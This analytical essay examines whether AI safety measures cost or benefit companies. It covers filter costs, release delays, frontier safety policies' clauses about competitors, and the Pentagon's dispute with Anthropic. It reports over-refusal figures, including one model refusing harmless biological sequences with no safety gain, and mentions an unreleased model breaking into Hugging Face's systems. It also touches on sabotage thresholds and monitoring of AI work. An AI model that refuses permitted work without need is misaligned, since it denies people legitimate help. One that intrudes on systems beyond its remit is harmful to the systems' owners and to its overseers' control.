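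Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the 2026 version reduced the extra computing power to about 1% and wrongful refusals to 0.05%. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on computing power to answer customers, the filter's cost would fall from $237 million to about $10 million. It would wrongly refuse about 500 of every million harmless requests, instead of 3,800. Most of the saving came from screening every conversation with a check that takes little computing power because it reuses calculations the model has already made. Only suspicious conversations go on to a larger filter. Protection also improved, and testers found only one serious weakness in 1,700 hours of attempted attacks.

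Anthropic tested its own product and measured the two costs on different models. Even so, the trend suggests that the cost of a given level of protection isn't fixed. A company that adopts a safeguard early pays the most for it, and rivals who wait can copy the cheaper version. The early adopter may therefore be at a disadvantage for a year or two, even if the safeguard eventually costs almost nothing.

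Wrongful refusals are also far more common for some customers than for others. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first version, found that the filter wrongly flagged 1.5% of general chemistry questions but 26% of very hard ones. Larger filters made fewer of these mistakes. In *BioFirewall* (2026), researchers asked three of Anthropic's models to screen biological sequences, some from toxins and some harmless:

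| Model | Refused toxin sequences | Refused harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Sonnet 5 refused nearly six times as many harmless sequences as Opus 4.8, but the difference in how many toxins they refused is within the margin of error. Much of Sonnet 5's extra caution seems to have added no safety. If a biologist switched to a rival because Sonnet 5 refused harmless sequences, Anthropic would lose a customer it could have kept without weakening its protection against toxins.

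In September 2026 Anthropic updated its Fable and Mythos models after customers complained about their cost, their frequent refusals and a requirement that Anthropic store customers' data to monitor for misuse. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the new versions were to intervene 85% less often in medical and biological questions and, for some users, about 60% less often in cybersecurity. This is evidence that the earlier safeguards annoyed buyers enough to worry the company, but it doesn't show how many had left or whether the looser safeguards let more misuse through.

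The same week, OpenAI announced that only trusted testers would initially get the strongest cyber abilities of its new model, Astra. It also warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Customers who switched between the two companies to avoid restrictions would therefore still have faced some.

### Delays

Delays can harm a company more than filters because better engineering can't shorten a delay after the fact. Anthropic held back its first chatbot in 2022 while OpenAI released ChatGPT, and in 2026 it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. It also put off the first stage of training a new model for more than a month to strengthen its defences against theft, a delay it disclosed in its prospectus for a stock-market listing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). In the prospectus,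 Anthropic warns investors that safety measures may slow its progress relative to competitors.

On 30 November, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported a further six-week delay. Amodei called it "very substantial", and more than 100 employees were moving to safety work.

By a rough calculation, a six-week delay could reduce Anthropic's revenue by $3.8 billion in one quarter. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion. At that rate, the next quarter's revenue would be about $24.4 billion. If the delay set all of that growth back by six weeks, revenue would be about 16% lower. This estimate is probably too high, because sales of existing models would keep growing, but it leaves out customers who switch to a rival during the delay and never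 return.

OpenAI had paused some of its work earlier in the autumn. By early December it was too soon to tell whether Anthropic had lost customers because of its latest delay. The pressure to respond to a rival's launch is easier to document. In September Anthropic was considering a new release to counter OpenAI's momentum after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, according to three sources cited in The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). Amodei had called for an industry-wide slowdown days earlier.

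### The race to the top

Amodei argues that responsible practices also help a company recruit, and that this puts pressure on its competitors. He writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of such a practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. The pressure is stronger when the careful company is also the leading one, but Amodei admits "a real tension", because being ahead speeds up the whole field.

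Suppose that publishing safety tests costs a company $50 million a year and attracts 20 excellent researchers who would otherwise have joined its rivals. Once the rivals publish their tests too, the company loses its hiring advantage, but the rivals now have a similar expense. A successful race to the top would therefore, in effect, give the companies a common rule without negotiation and leave the company that started it with no lasting advantage or handicap.

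Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Outsiders can't easily check this because the sales never happened, and a chief executive has reason to present his company as principled. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic can legally accept such losses. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), tells investors that the company must balance their financial interests against its public purpose. But Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks it plays down how much Anthropic is willing to give up for safety.

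Companies do adopt one another's practices, though not always for the reason Amodei gives. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The order fits the race to the top, but governments were also asking companies for such policies at the time. Anthropic may copy its competitors too. In September 2026, it introduced a system to monitor misuse without storing business customers' data, and Axios noted that the system closely resembled one OpenAI had recently previewed.

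Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, is more suspicious. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, because they would require rivals to adopt testing and auditing that it already does. He believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". If Karpf is right about the proposals, regulation could turn Anthropic's early safety work into an advantage even if no customers cared about it. This would be a different mechanism from the one Amodei describes, though it wouldn't make the rules bad.

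### What recruits and customers reward

Staff movements give the race to the top some support. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned, complaining that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and soon joined Anthropic. In 2025 SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. SignalFire couldn't tell how many moved because of safety. Anthropic was also growing fast, its shares were rising in value, and programmers liked its products.

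A reputation for safety can also raise expectations that a company then fails to meet. The State of AI describes an employee named Coxon who joined Anthropic in 2026 for its safety reputation and later resigned. He said the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing.

Trust doesn't seem to decide which AI product the general public uses most. For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Among respondents who ranked both products being compared, 59% trusted Claude more than ChatGPT and 66% trusted it more than Gemini. But only 7% used Claude as their main assistant, while 58% used ChatGPT and 25% used Gemini. For coding, though, a third of users relied most on Claude.

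Claude's reputation for trustworthiness also comes mainly from people who already use it. Of its users, 76% placed it among the three assistants they trusted most, compared with 41% of people who had heard of it but didn't use it. Zou, of the company Profound, concludes that people come to trust Claude by using it. The gap could also arise because people who distrust Claude never start using it or soon stop.

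Zou also asked people to choose between imaginary subscriptions with different prices and privacy terms. They valued keeping human reviewers out of their conversations at $11.20 a month. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), a pricing experiment, people who used a personalised AI service offered more than theory predicted for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak. These results suggest that people will pay for some kinds of protection, but both experiments measured what buyers would pay to protect themselves, not to prevent harm to others. The label was also a perfect guarantee, which no AI company can offer against catastrophe.

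Safety might also earn companies money by increasing people's trust in AI. In a survey on AI agents, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), each one-unit increase in respondents' trust in AI was associated with 1.52 times the odds of being willing to pay a monthly fee for an agent. Among those willing to pay, trust did not significantly predict how much. If trust causes people to buy, a careful company might enlarge the market for all AI companies, including careless rivals. The survey measured trust in AI generally, so it can't show that people would pay extra for a safer company's agent.

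Business customers have more money and more reason to ask about safeguards. In 2024 Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, asked companies why they had moved to a new AI model. Security and safety came first at 46%, ahead of price at 44% and performance at 42%. A bank could give that top answer because it wants to keep its customers' records secret or because it worries about AI-assisted terrorism, but the first reason is surely much more common. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* points out that Menlo is also an investor in Anthropic.

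A reputation for firm limits can also put off business customers. Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use led to a dispute with the Pentagon, and the company warns in its prospectus that other customers may delay or cancel purchases as a result, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

### When a company fails at safety

Character.AI let people talk to invented characters and was once worth more than $1 billion. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued it, alleging that one of its chatbots contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and other families later filed similar suits. In November 2025 the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats. It declared bankruptcy in October 2026, and in early December it announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

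The lawsuits probably hurt Character.AI, but it had other problems. Two months before the first of these suits, Google hired the company's founders and part of its research team in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion, which also paid off its early investors. Character.AI had therefore already lost much of what made it valuable. Many of its users paid nothing, and it competed with much larger companies whose assistants could also play characters.

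It is also unclear whether more careful companies gained. The safety rules California adopted for companion chatbots in October 2025 also bind companies that had protected children from the start. But the case suggests that a company can pay heavily for harm when the victims are identifiable and their families can sue.

### What could show that safety pays

Anthropic is the frontier company best known for safety and one of the most successful, but safety may not be the reason for its success. According to Menlo's surveys, its share of American businesses' spending on AI language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) credits Claude Code, the company's programming tool, which customers have built so deeply into their own systems that switching would be expensive. Success could also have enabled Anthropic's safety work, since a company with billions in revenue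 can afford more safety research.

Anthropic's weaker third quarter fits PitchBook's explanation better. Mowshowitz blames the slower growth on models that users disliked, OpenAI's impressive Astra, and the data-storage requirement, which was itself a safeguard. Growth slowed even though Anthropic was still known for safety. It might have slowed more without that reputation, however, and one company's history can't settle the question.

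An experiment could measure the commercial value of telling customers about protections against catastrophic misuse. An AI supplier could give all its new business customers the same sales material, and also show a random half of them an independent audit of those protections. If 82% of the customers shown the audit renewed their contracts and 80% of the others did, the difference would be that value. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 6,000 customers in each group, which is feasible for the largest AI companies.

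It is even easier to test how much business a company loses through strict filters. When Anthropic loosened its biology safeguards in September, it could have done so for randomly chosen customers first, then compared how much each group used its models and how many left for a rival. A company would not want to weaken filters against truly dangerous requests for an experiment, but it could vary only how they affect harmless requests, for example by giving some customers a quicker human review when a filter blocks them by mistake.

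A company could test whether a safety commitment attracts recruits by mentioning it in a random selection of its job advertisements, then comparing who applies and who accepts with and without the mention. To test Amodei's mechanism, researchers would also have to follow the companies that the recruits turned down and record whether they adopted the same commitment sooner than companies that had lost nobody over it.

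## What AI companies' safety policies say about competitors

Several AI companies have stated in their frontier safety policies what they would do if a competitor went ahead without comparable safeguards. In these policies, each company explains how it will test its models for catastrophic abilities and what it will do if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies and lists plans to halt development among their shared features. Such a plan can be a competitive handicap only if the company would carry it out while its rivals kept going, so the policy's wording about rivals matters a lot.

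### Anthropic's promise of 2023

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it based the policy on if-then commitments, under which it would apply stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model had dangerous abilities. It grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the safety levels of biology laboratories. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because models that powerful were still several generations away.

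The promise to pause followed from this structure. If Anthropic's next model would need ASL-3 safeguards and they weren't ready, the company had to stop training it until they were, even if OpenAI and Google kept training theirs. As late as May 2025, Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless adequate protections were in place.

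Anthropic's promise was formally unilateral, but the company expected others to follow before long. It hoped that they would introduce similar policies and that evidence of dangerous abilities in AI models would persuade governments to act. It already suspected that no company could provide the strongest safeguards alone, such as protection against misuse by foreign states, and hoped that governments would be helping by the time models needed those safeguards.

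OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar policies, and a few governments began to require them. But by February 2026, Anthropic judged that governments had moved slowly and come to care more about competitiveness and growth than safety.

### Exceptions and amendments before 2026

The promise to pause always had exceptions. The 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 the company added a much broader exception in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this seriously endangered the world. The rationale was that Anthropic would add little to the danger in that case. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and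 press the US government to regulate. From then on the RSP was a conditional commitment, although its opening sentence still read as unilateral.

Anthropic also loosened the policy in ways unrelated to competitors. In the policy's first year, the company finished one round of tests three days late, according to its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). The next version allowed six months between rounds instead of three because, Anthropic said, the old schedule had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. In March 2025 the company dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below.

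On 14 May 2025, shortly before it first activated ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that the company no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic reasoned that the main biological danger at that level came from large numbers of users tricking a model into helping them, and that a few dishonest employees would add little to it. That may be right, but Anthropic still relaxed a requirement just before it had to meet it. Competition therefore can't be the only reason companies weaken their commitments, since some requirements turn out to be impractical, badly designed or inconvenient.

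### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its whole safety policy with version 3.0. In it, Anthropic said it faced a collective action problem because the danger to society depends on every developer's models, not only its own. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research, so in Anthropic's view the pause could leave the world less safe.

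The claim that a pause would increase the danger is stronger than the claim that it would hurt Anthropic. In the race models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Gan, a competitor that restrains itself alone falls behind but still makes disaster somewhat less likely. A pause would increase the danger only if the careful company contributed something to safety that it would lose by falling behind, such as research that is possible only on the best models, or influence over regulation. Neither model includes such a contribution. Anthropic may well make one, but the policy includes no estimate of its size, and any company has a motive to believe that its own lead makes the world safer.

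For four kinds of dangerous ability, version 3.0 sets out what Anthropic plans to do alone and what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic considers two of these nearest: helping people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and having the opportunity to sabotage important work. For these two, the company expects to meet its industry-wide recommendations by itself, but doesn't guarantee it.

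The difference between what Anthropic plans to do and what it recommends for the industry is much greater for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic plans to run ambitious security projects, keep central records of its AI development and have AI search them for signs of trouble, test its models' behaviour, and publish reports that outsiders review. It recommends that every frontier developer be able to argue convincingly that neither attackers backed by the most powerful states nor the company's own chief executive could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Because Anthropic's plan is a list of tasks, the company could complete them all without meeting the safety standard it recommends, and it has not promised to stop if that happens.

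Two new kinds of document partly replace the old requirements. One is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, in which Anthropic publishes goals and grades its own progress. The goals are "not hard commitments", but the company says it will try not to lower one merely because it can't reach it. By April 2026 it had achieved two of them, having launched its security projects and finished an internal report on how changes to its data storage could improve its safeguards.

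Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. The company may argue that a model adds little danger because rivals' models pose the same danger anyway, but if the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish what it knows about those rivals' abilities and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the report needs approval not only from executives but also from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which selects some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. These reports could eventually provide better evidence about competition than the policy does, although Anthropic would still be describing its own rivals.

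### When Anthropic promises to wait

Appendix A of the policy contains Anthropic's commitments about competitors. It covers three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay if necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
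| There is strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument | Overall protection at least as good as theirs | Yes |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The first commitment closely follows Armstrong and colleagues' result that a leader can only be as careful as its lead allows. The third writes a race to the top into policy by requiring Anthropic to try to copy a rival's improvement even if no customer asks for it.

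Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in a close race with a careless rival. Suppose that it and two competitors are all about to finish a highly capable model, and only one of the competitors has good safeguards. Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies, because it isn't clearly ahead and not every competitor can show that its model is safe. If the careful competitor had adopted the same policy, the one careless company would leave both of them free to go ahead.

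Anthropic's first two commitments also don't bind it when it is unsure about competitors, because they take effect only on clear or strong evidence. The company expects that it will often lack enough information to tell whether a situation applies, which is likely because rivals keep their unreleased models and some of their safeguards secret. Companies that want Anthropic to wait for them would have to show it what they are doing. Anthropic encourages them to do so and says it intends to demonstrate its own safety measures as well.

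### Changes up to July 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026 but left the three commitments unchanged. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company could also pause in situations the appendix doesn't cover, and Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. It had always been free to pause, since a company can be more careful than its policy requires. Rivals can infer from the clarification that Anthropic might pause in these situations, but not when.

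Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, which now covers models that could replace the few world-leading specialists needed to develop them. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, let Anthropic restrict completely unredacted Risk Reports to a group of at least 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could read them. The company wanted to protect sensitive information as it grew, but fewer employees can now check whether the public version leaves out something important.

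The revisions that matter most for competition change the definition of a "highly capable" model, because the first two commitments in the appendix apply only to such models. In version 3.0, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year. In version 3.4, a model qualifies if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research.

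Anthropic uses "dramatically" to mean at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to the research. Suppose that better chips and algorithms used to multiply the effective computing power behind AI by nine each year. Twice that pace would be two years' progress in one, or a factor of 81. If progress from other sources then slowed to a factor of three, and AI's contribution brought it back up to nine, AI would have doubled the pace. Anthropic would not count this as a dramatic acceleration, because progress would be no faster than before. Its promises to delay would then apply only if its models could also replace its whole research staff. The company argues that there could be good reason to expect steady progress when AI only offsets a slowdown, and says it wants to detect the start of a runaway acceleration.

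### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI's 2023 framework ruled out releasing any model that posed more than a "medium" risk after safeguards. The revised *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) instead distinguishes "High" capabilities, which would significantly increase existing dangers of severe harm, from "Critical" ones, which would create new kinds of danger. OpenAI promises to have sufficient safeguards before releasing a model with High capabilities, and before further developing one with Critical capabilities.

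A section on "marginal risk" allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements for a kind of capability if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability of that kind without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and conclude that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to prove this.

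If a rival had already released a similar model, OpenAI's new framework could allow it to release a "Critical" model with weaker safeguards than it had planned. It would still need some safeguards, and it could not release the model if it thought the release would make severe harm meaningfully more likely. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model with "critical risk" in this situation, which is partly right, but "Critical" in the framework describes what a model can do, not how much danger remains after safeguards.

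To see how the clause might work, suppose OpenAI's filters block 99% of requests for help with a biological weapon, while a rival's equally capable model blocks 20%. An attacker OpenAI turns away can go to the rival, so OpenAI might honestly conclude that blocking only 60% would add little danger. If every other developer reasoned the same way, they could all end up just above 20%, and the least careful company would have set the industry's standard. Each company's decision could be reasonable on its own, but a terrorist who needed several attempts would have many more places to try. If the rival later improved its filters, it is unclear whether the others would restore theirs.

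OpenAI keeps its full safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival has done without them, whereas Anthropic promises to delay only if it has good evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind. If neither company knew what a third was doing, OpenAI's requirements would still apply but Anthropic's promises to delay would not. OpenAI's policy is therefore stricter in this respect, but it also lets the company take rivals into account in a second, less demanding way. When OpenAI's safety advisers judge whether safeguards are sufficient, they may consider the risk that other companies' models already create, and the conditions in the marginal-risk section don't apply to that judgement.

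In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz notes that other laboratories also do some of the things he criticises OpenAI for, but adds that "Reality does not grade on a curve." The same objection applies to every clause about marginal risk, because a company may be right that its own model adds little danger while all the companies together create far too much.

In August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused part of its training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and suffered "great cost and delays" to its research. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring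 used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. The company did not make these steps conditional on its rivals doing the same, and it did not invoke its clause on competitors.

OpenAI was also rewriting the framework itself, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* explains that the company was still working on rules for its training practices in late September. OpenAI's August announcement doesn't mention the clause on competitors, so it's unclear from the announcement whether the new framework will keep it.

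### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind gave itself more freedom than OpenAI in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It did not set conditions like OpenAI's, such as announcing the change or staying more careful than the least careful rival. DeepMind noted that some safeguards do society much less good if only one company adopts them, so it described them as recommendations for the industry. It wrote that whether it followed its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. A year later, Anthropic made almost the same distinction between what it would do itself and what it recommended for the industry.

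Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, committed the company to stop developing any model that would "uniquely enable" one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios, if the company could not reduce the risk. But once a competitor's model makes the same attack possible, Meta's model no longer enables it uniquely, so Meta could go ahead without using any exception to its policy.

OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this problem in some of their thresholds by comparing a model with the technology of a fixed past year. OpenAI asks how much a model would help a novice make a biological weapon compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons uses, as an example baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A rival's release can't change either baseline, so the companies would still have to admit that their model is dangerous,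 even if they then decided that it added little to the overall risk.

In August 2025 xAI said it would release a model only if the model answered fewer than one in 20 of the dangerous requests in its tests. This fixed limit doesn't depend on competitors, and outsiders can check it more easily than a judgement about the whole industry. But its usefulness depends on the quality of the tests, and xAI can change the limit.

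AI companies have borrowed safety practices from one another, and may also have borrowed conditions for relaxing them. In footnotes to its 2025 framework, OpenAI notes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards resemble Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for which dangers to track. Anthropic had hoped for roughly this kind of influence. But within six months of Anthropic's footnote about lowering its requirements, DeepMind and OpenAI had also published clauses that made some safeguards depend on what rivals did. They may have reached the same idea independently, since they faced similar competition.

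### Whether Anthropic broke its promise

Critics of version 3.0 argue that Anthropic had encouraged people to treat the promise to pause as binding. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy, published the essay "RSPs Are Pauses Done Right". He argued that such a policy was better than a general call to pause because it specified when a company would stop and what it would have to do before resuming. Someone who joined Anthropic or campaigned less hard for regulation because of that promise could reasonably feel misled in 2026.

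The critics also think the change weakens every later promise. A commitment matters most when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew this one before it had ever forced the company to stop. Rivals and governments might now expect Anthropic to rewrite Appendix A too if it ever required a long delay. The appendix would then be less useful even to Anthropic, because rivals have little reason to be careful in return for a promise they don't believe.

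Chris Painter, METR's policy director, had read a draft of version 3.0. He told *Time* that he understood the change, but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

In the same article Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied that it would help nobody if the company stopped training models while its competitors raced ahead. Anthropic could have kept the promise in name by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but it wrote that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. A promise that a company expects to break or redefine can do harm, because legislators may think the problem is under control. By this reasoning, an honest conditional commitment protects the public better than an impressive one that nobody would keep.

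Anthropic did not break its promise in the narrow sense. It introduced ASL-3 safeguards when its models needed them. The policy also allowed the board to change it, and Anthropic had always described it as a document that would develop. But Anthropic had also called this promise a commitment. The company's reply is a good defence of what it wrote in 2026, but a much weaker one of how it and its staff had described the policy for the previous two years.

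Anthropic could also have chosen a middle option between promising an unlimited pause and making no promise to pause in a close race. For example, it could have promised to delay a dangerous model for up to three months, whatever its rivals did. That would have limited its possible loss while giving the public some protection and other companies a clear chance to join.

The law may eventually make such wording matter more. California can fine large developers that don't follow the safety frameworks they publish under its 2025 frontier AI law. Anthropic addresses these requirements in a separate compliance framework, and the RSP remains voluntary. OpenAI likewise covers its obligations under California and EU law in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Companies that risk fines for breaking a promise have a reason to word it cautiously even if they aren't worried about competitors.

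### What the change of text proves

Version 3.0 is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders believed, or wanted others to think they believed, that pausing unilaterally would do more harm than good, but not that the company had lost ground to competitors. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and that it had introduced ASL-3 safeguards alone and "at reasonable costs". ASL-3 was the only strict safety level it had tried, and it predicted that the costs of the next levels would not be reasonable.

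Competition was only part of the explanation. Anthropic had also found it surprisingly hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory studies didn't settle the question, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time they ended. A company will struggle to persuade its rivals to stop if it can't prove that its own model is dangerous.

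Some of the higher requirements might also have been impossible for any company to meet alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A company with no competitors would face the same obstacle, though it would lose less by waiting until the obstacle was gone.

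Companies' actions later in 2026 also show that the text of their policies is a poor guide to their conduct. OpenAI paused some of its training in August, and in November Anthropic postponed its next model by six weeks, under a policy that promised less than the one it had replaced. By then both companies were talking about pacing the whole industry. Evidently a company could still slow down after dropping a promise to pause, and making that promise in 2023 hadn't guaranteed that it would.

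Anthropic kept at least one expensive commitment when it rewrote the RSP in February 2026. That same week, it refused to drop its separate limits on military uses of its models, although it risked losing the Pentagon as a customer.

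## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and cyberattacks, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning killing by fully autonomous weapons.

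These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the limits, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon accepted this arrangement. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

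Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that Google, OpenAI and xAI signed agreements of the same size that month. But Anthropic had a head start. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, later called it a mistake that the department had been "solely reliant on one model".

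### How official thinking changed

In 2022, Pentagon officials saw safety as a way to get AI into use. The *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* argued that without trust in a system, soldiers would not use it effectively and the public would not support it. Testing and clear rules were supposed to create that trust.

Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, reflects similar thinking. The directive, updated in January 2023, doesn't ban such weapons, but it requires realistic testing and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the reviews if the military need is urgent.

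In his AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Hegseth wrote that the danger of moving too slowly outweighs the danger of "imperfect alignment", and ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The Pentagon had believed in 2022 that restraint would help it, but now believed that restraint would hold it back. Neither Hegseth nor the 2022 officials published figures on how quickly the military had adopted AI systems with and without strict safeguards.

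Google had already changed its position on military work in 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. The company let the contract lapse and pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. Later that year it withdrew from bidding for a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because the work might have conflicted with its new principles.

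Google dropped the pledge in February 2025. Executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. Five months later, the company signed its $200 million agreement with the Pentagon. Google had lost some military business because of the pledge, but the government had not tried to drive away its other customers.

### The ultimatum

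In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, an AI platform for military staff. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contracts from December. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that "lawful" was too weak a limit on surveillance, because existing laws predate the surveillance that AI makes possible. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, for example. Few officials have time to read millions of such records, but an AI system could combine them into a profile of almost everybody.

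At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created with saboteurs and spies in mind. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that Claude was too dangerous to use, and the second implied that it was essential to the military. Hegseth also praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the meeting and said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns.

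Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred any company that did business with the military from doing business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

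He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning, Michael sent Amodei more contract language with the message "I think we are very close here".

### OpenAI's terms

Huamani (2026) notes in *Judge* that OpenAI announced its own agreement hours after the government punished Anthropic. OpenAI accepted use for "all lawful purposes" but said it also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons.

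Anthropic's terms prohibited the two uses whether or not they were legal, while OpenAI tied its limits mainly to existing laws and Pentagon policies, including Directive 3000.09. OpenAI would also provide its models only through the cloud, keep control of its own safety filters and have staff with security clearances oversee the work. These arrangements gave OpenAI some technical means of noticing or blocking misuse, which Anthropic lacked.

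Critics objected that a promise to follow the law adds little, especially when a defence secretary can rewrite the department's policies. OpenAI replied that its contract referred to the laws and policies as they stood at the time, so later changes would not loosen it. But Altman admitted the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and within days OpenAI announced an amendment that explicitly excluded intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. In a memo to staff, Amodei had called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater".

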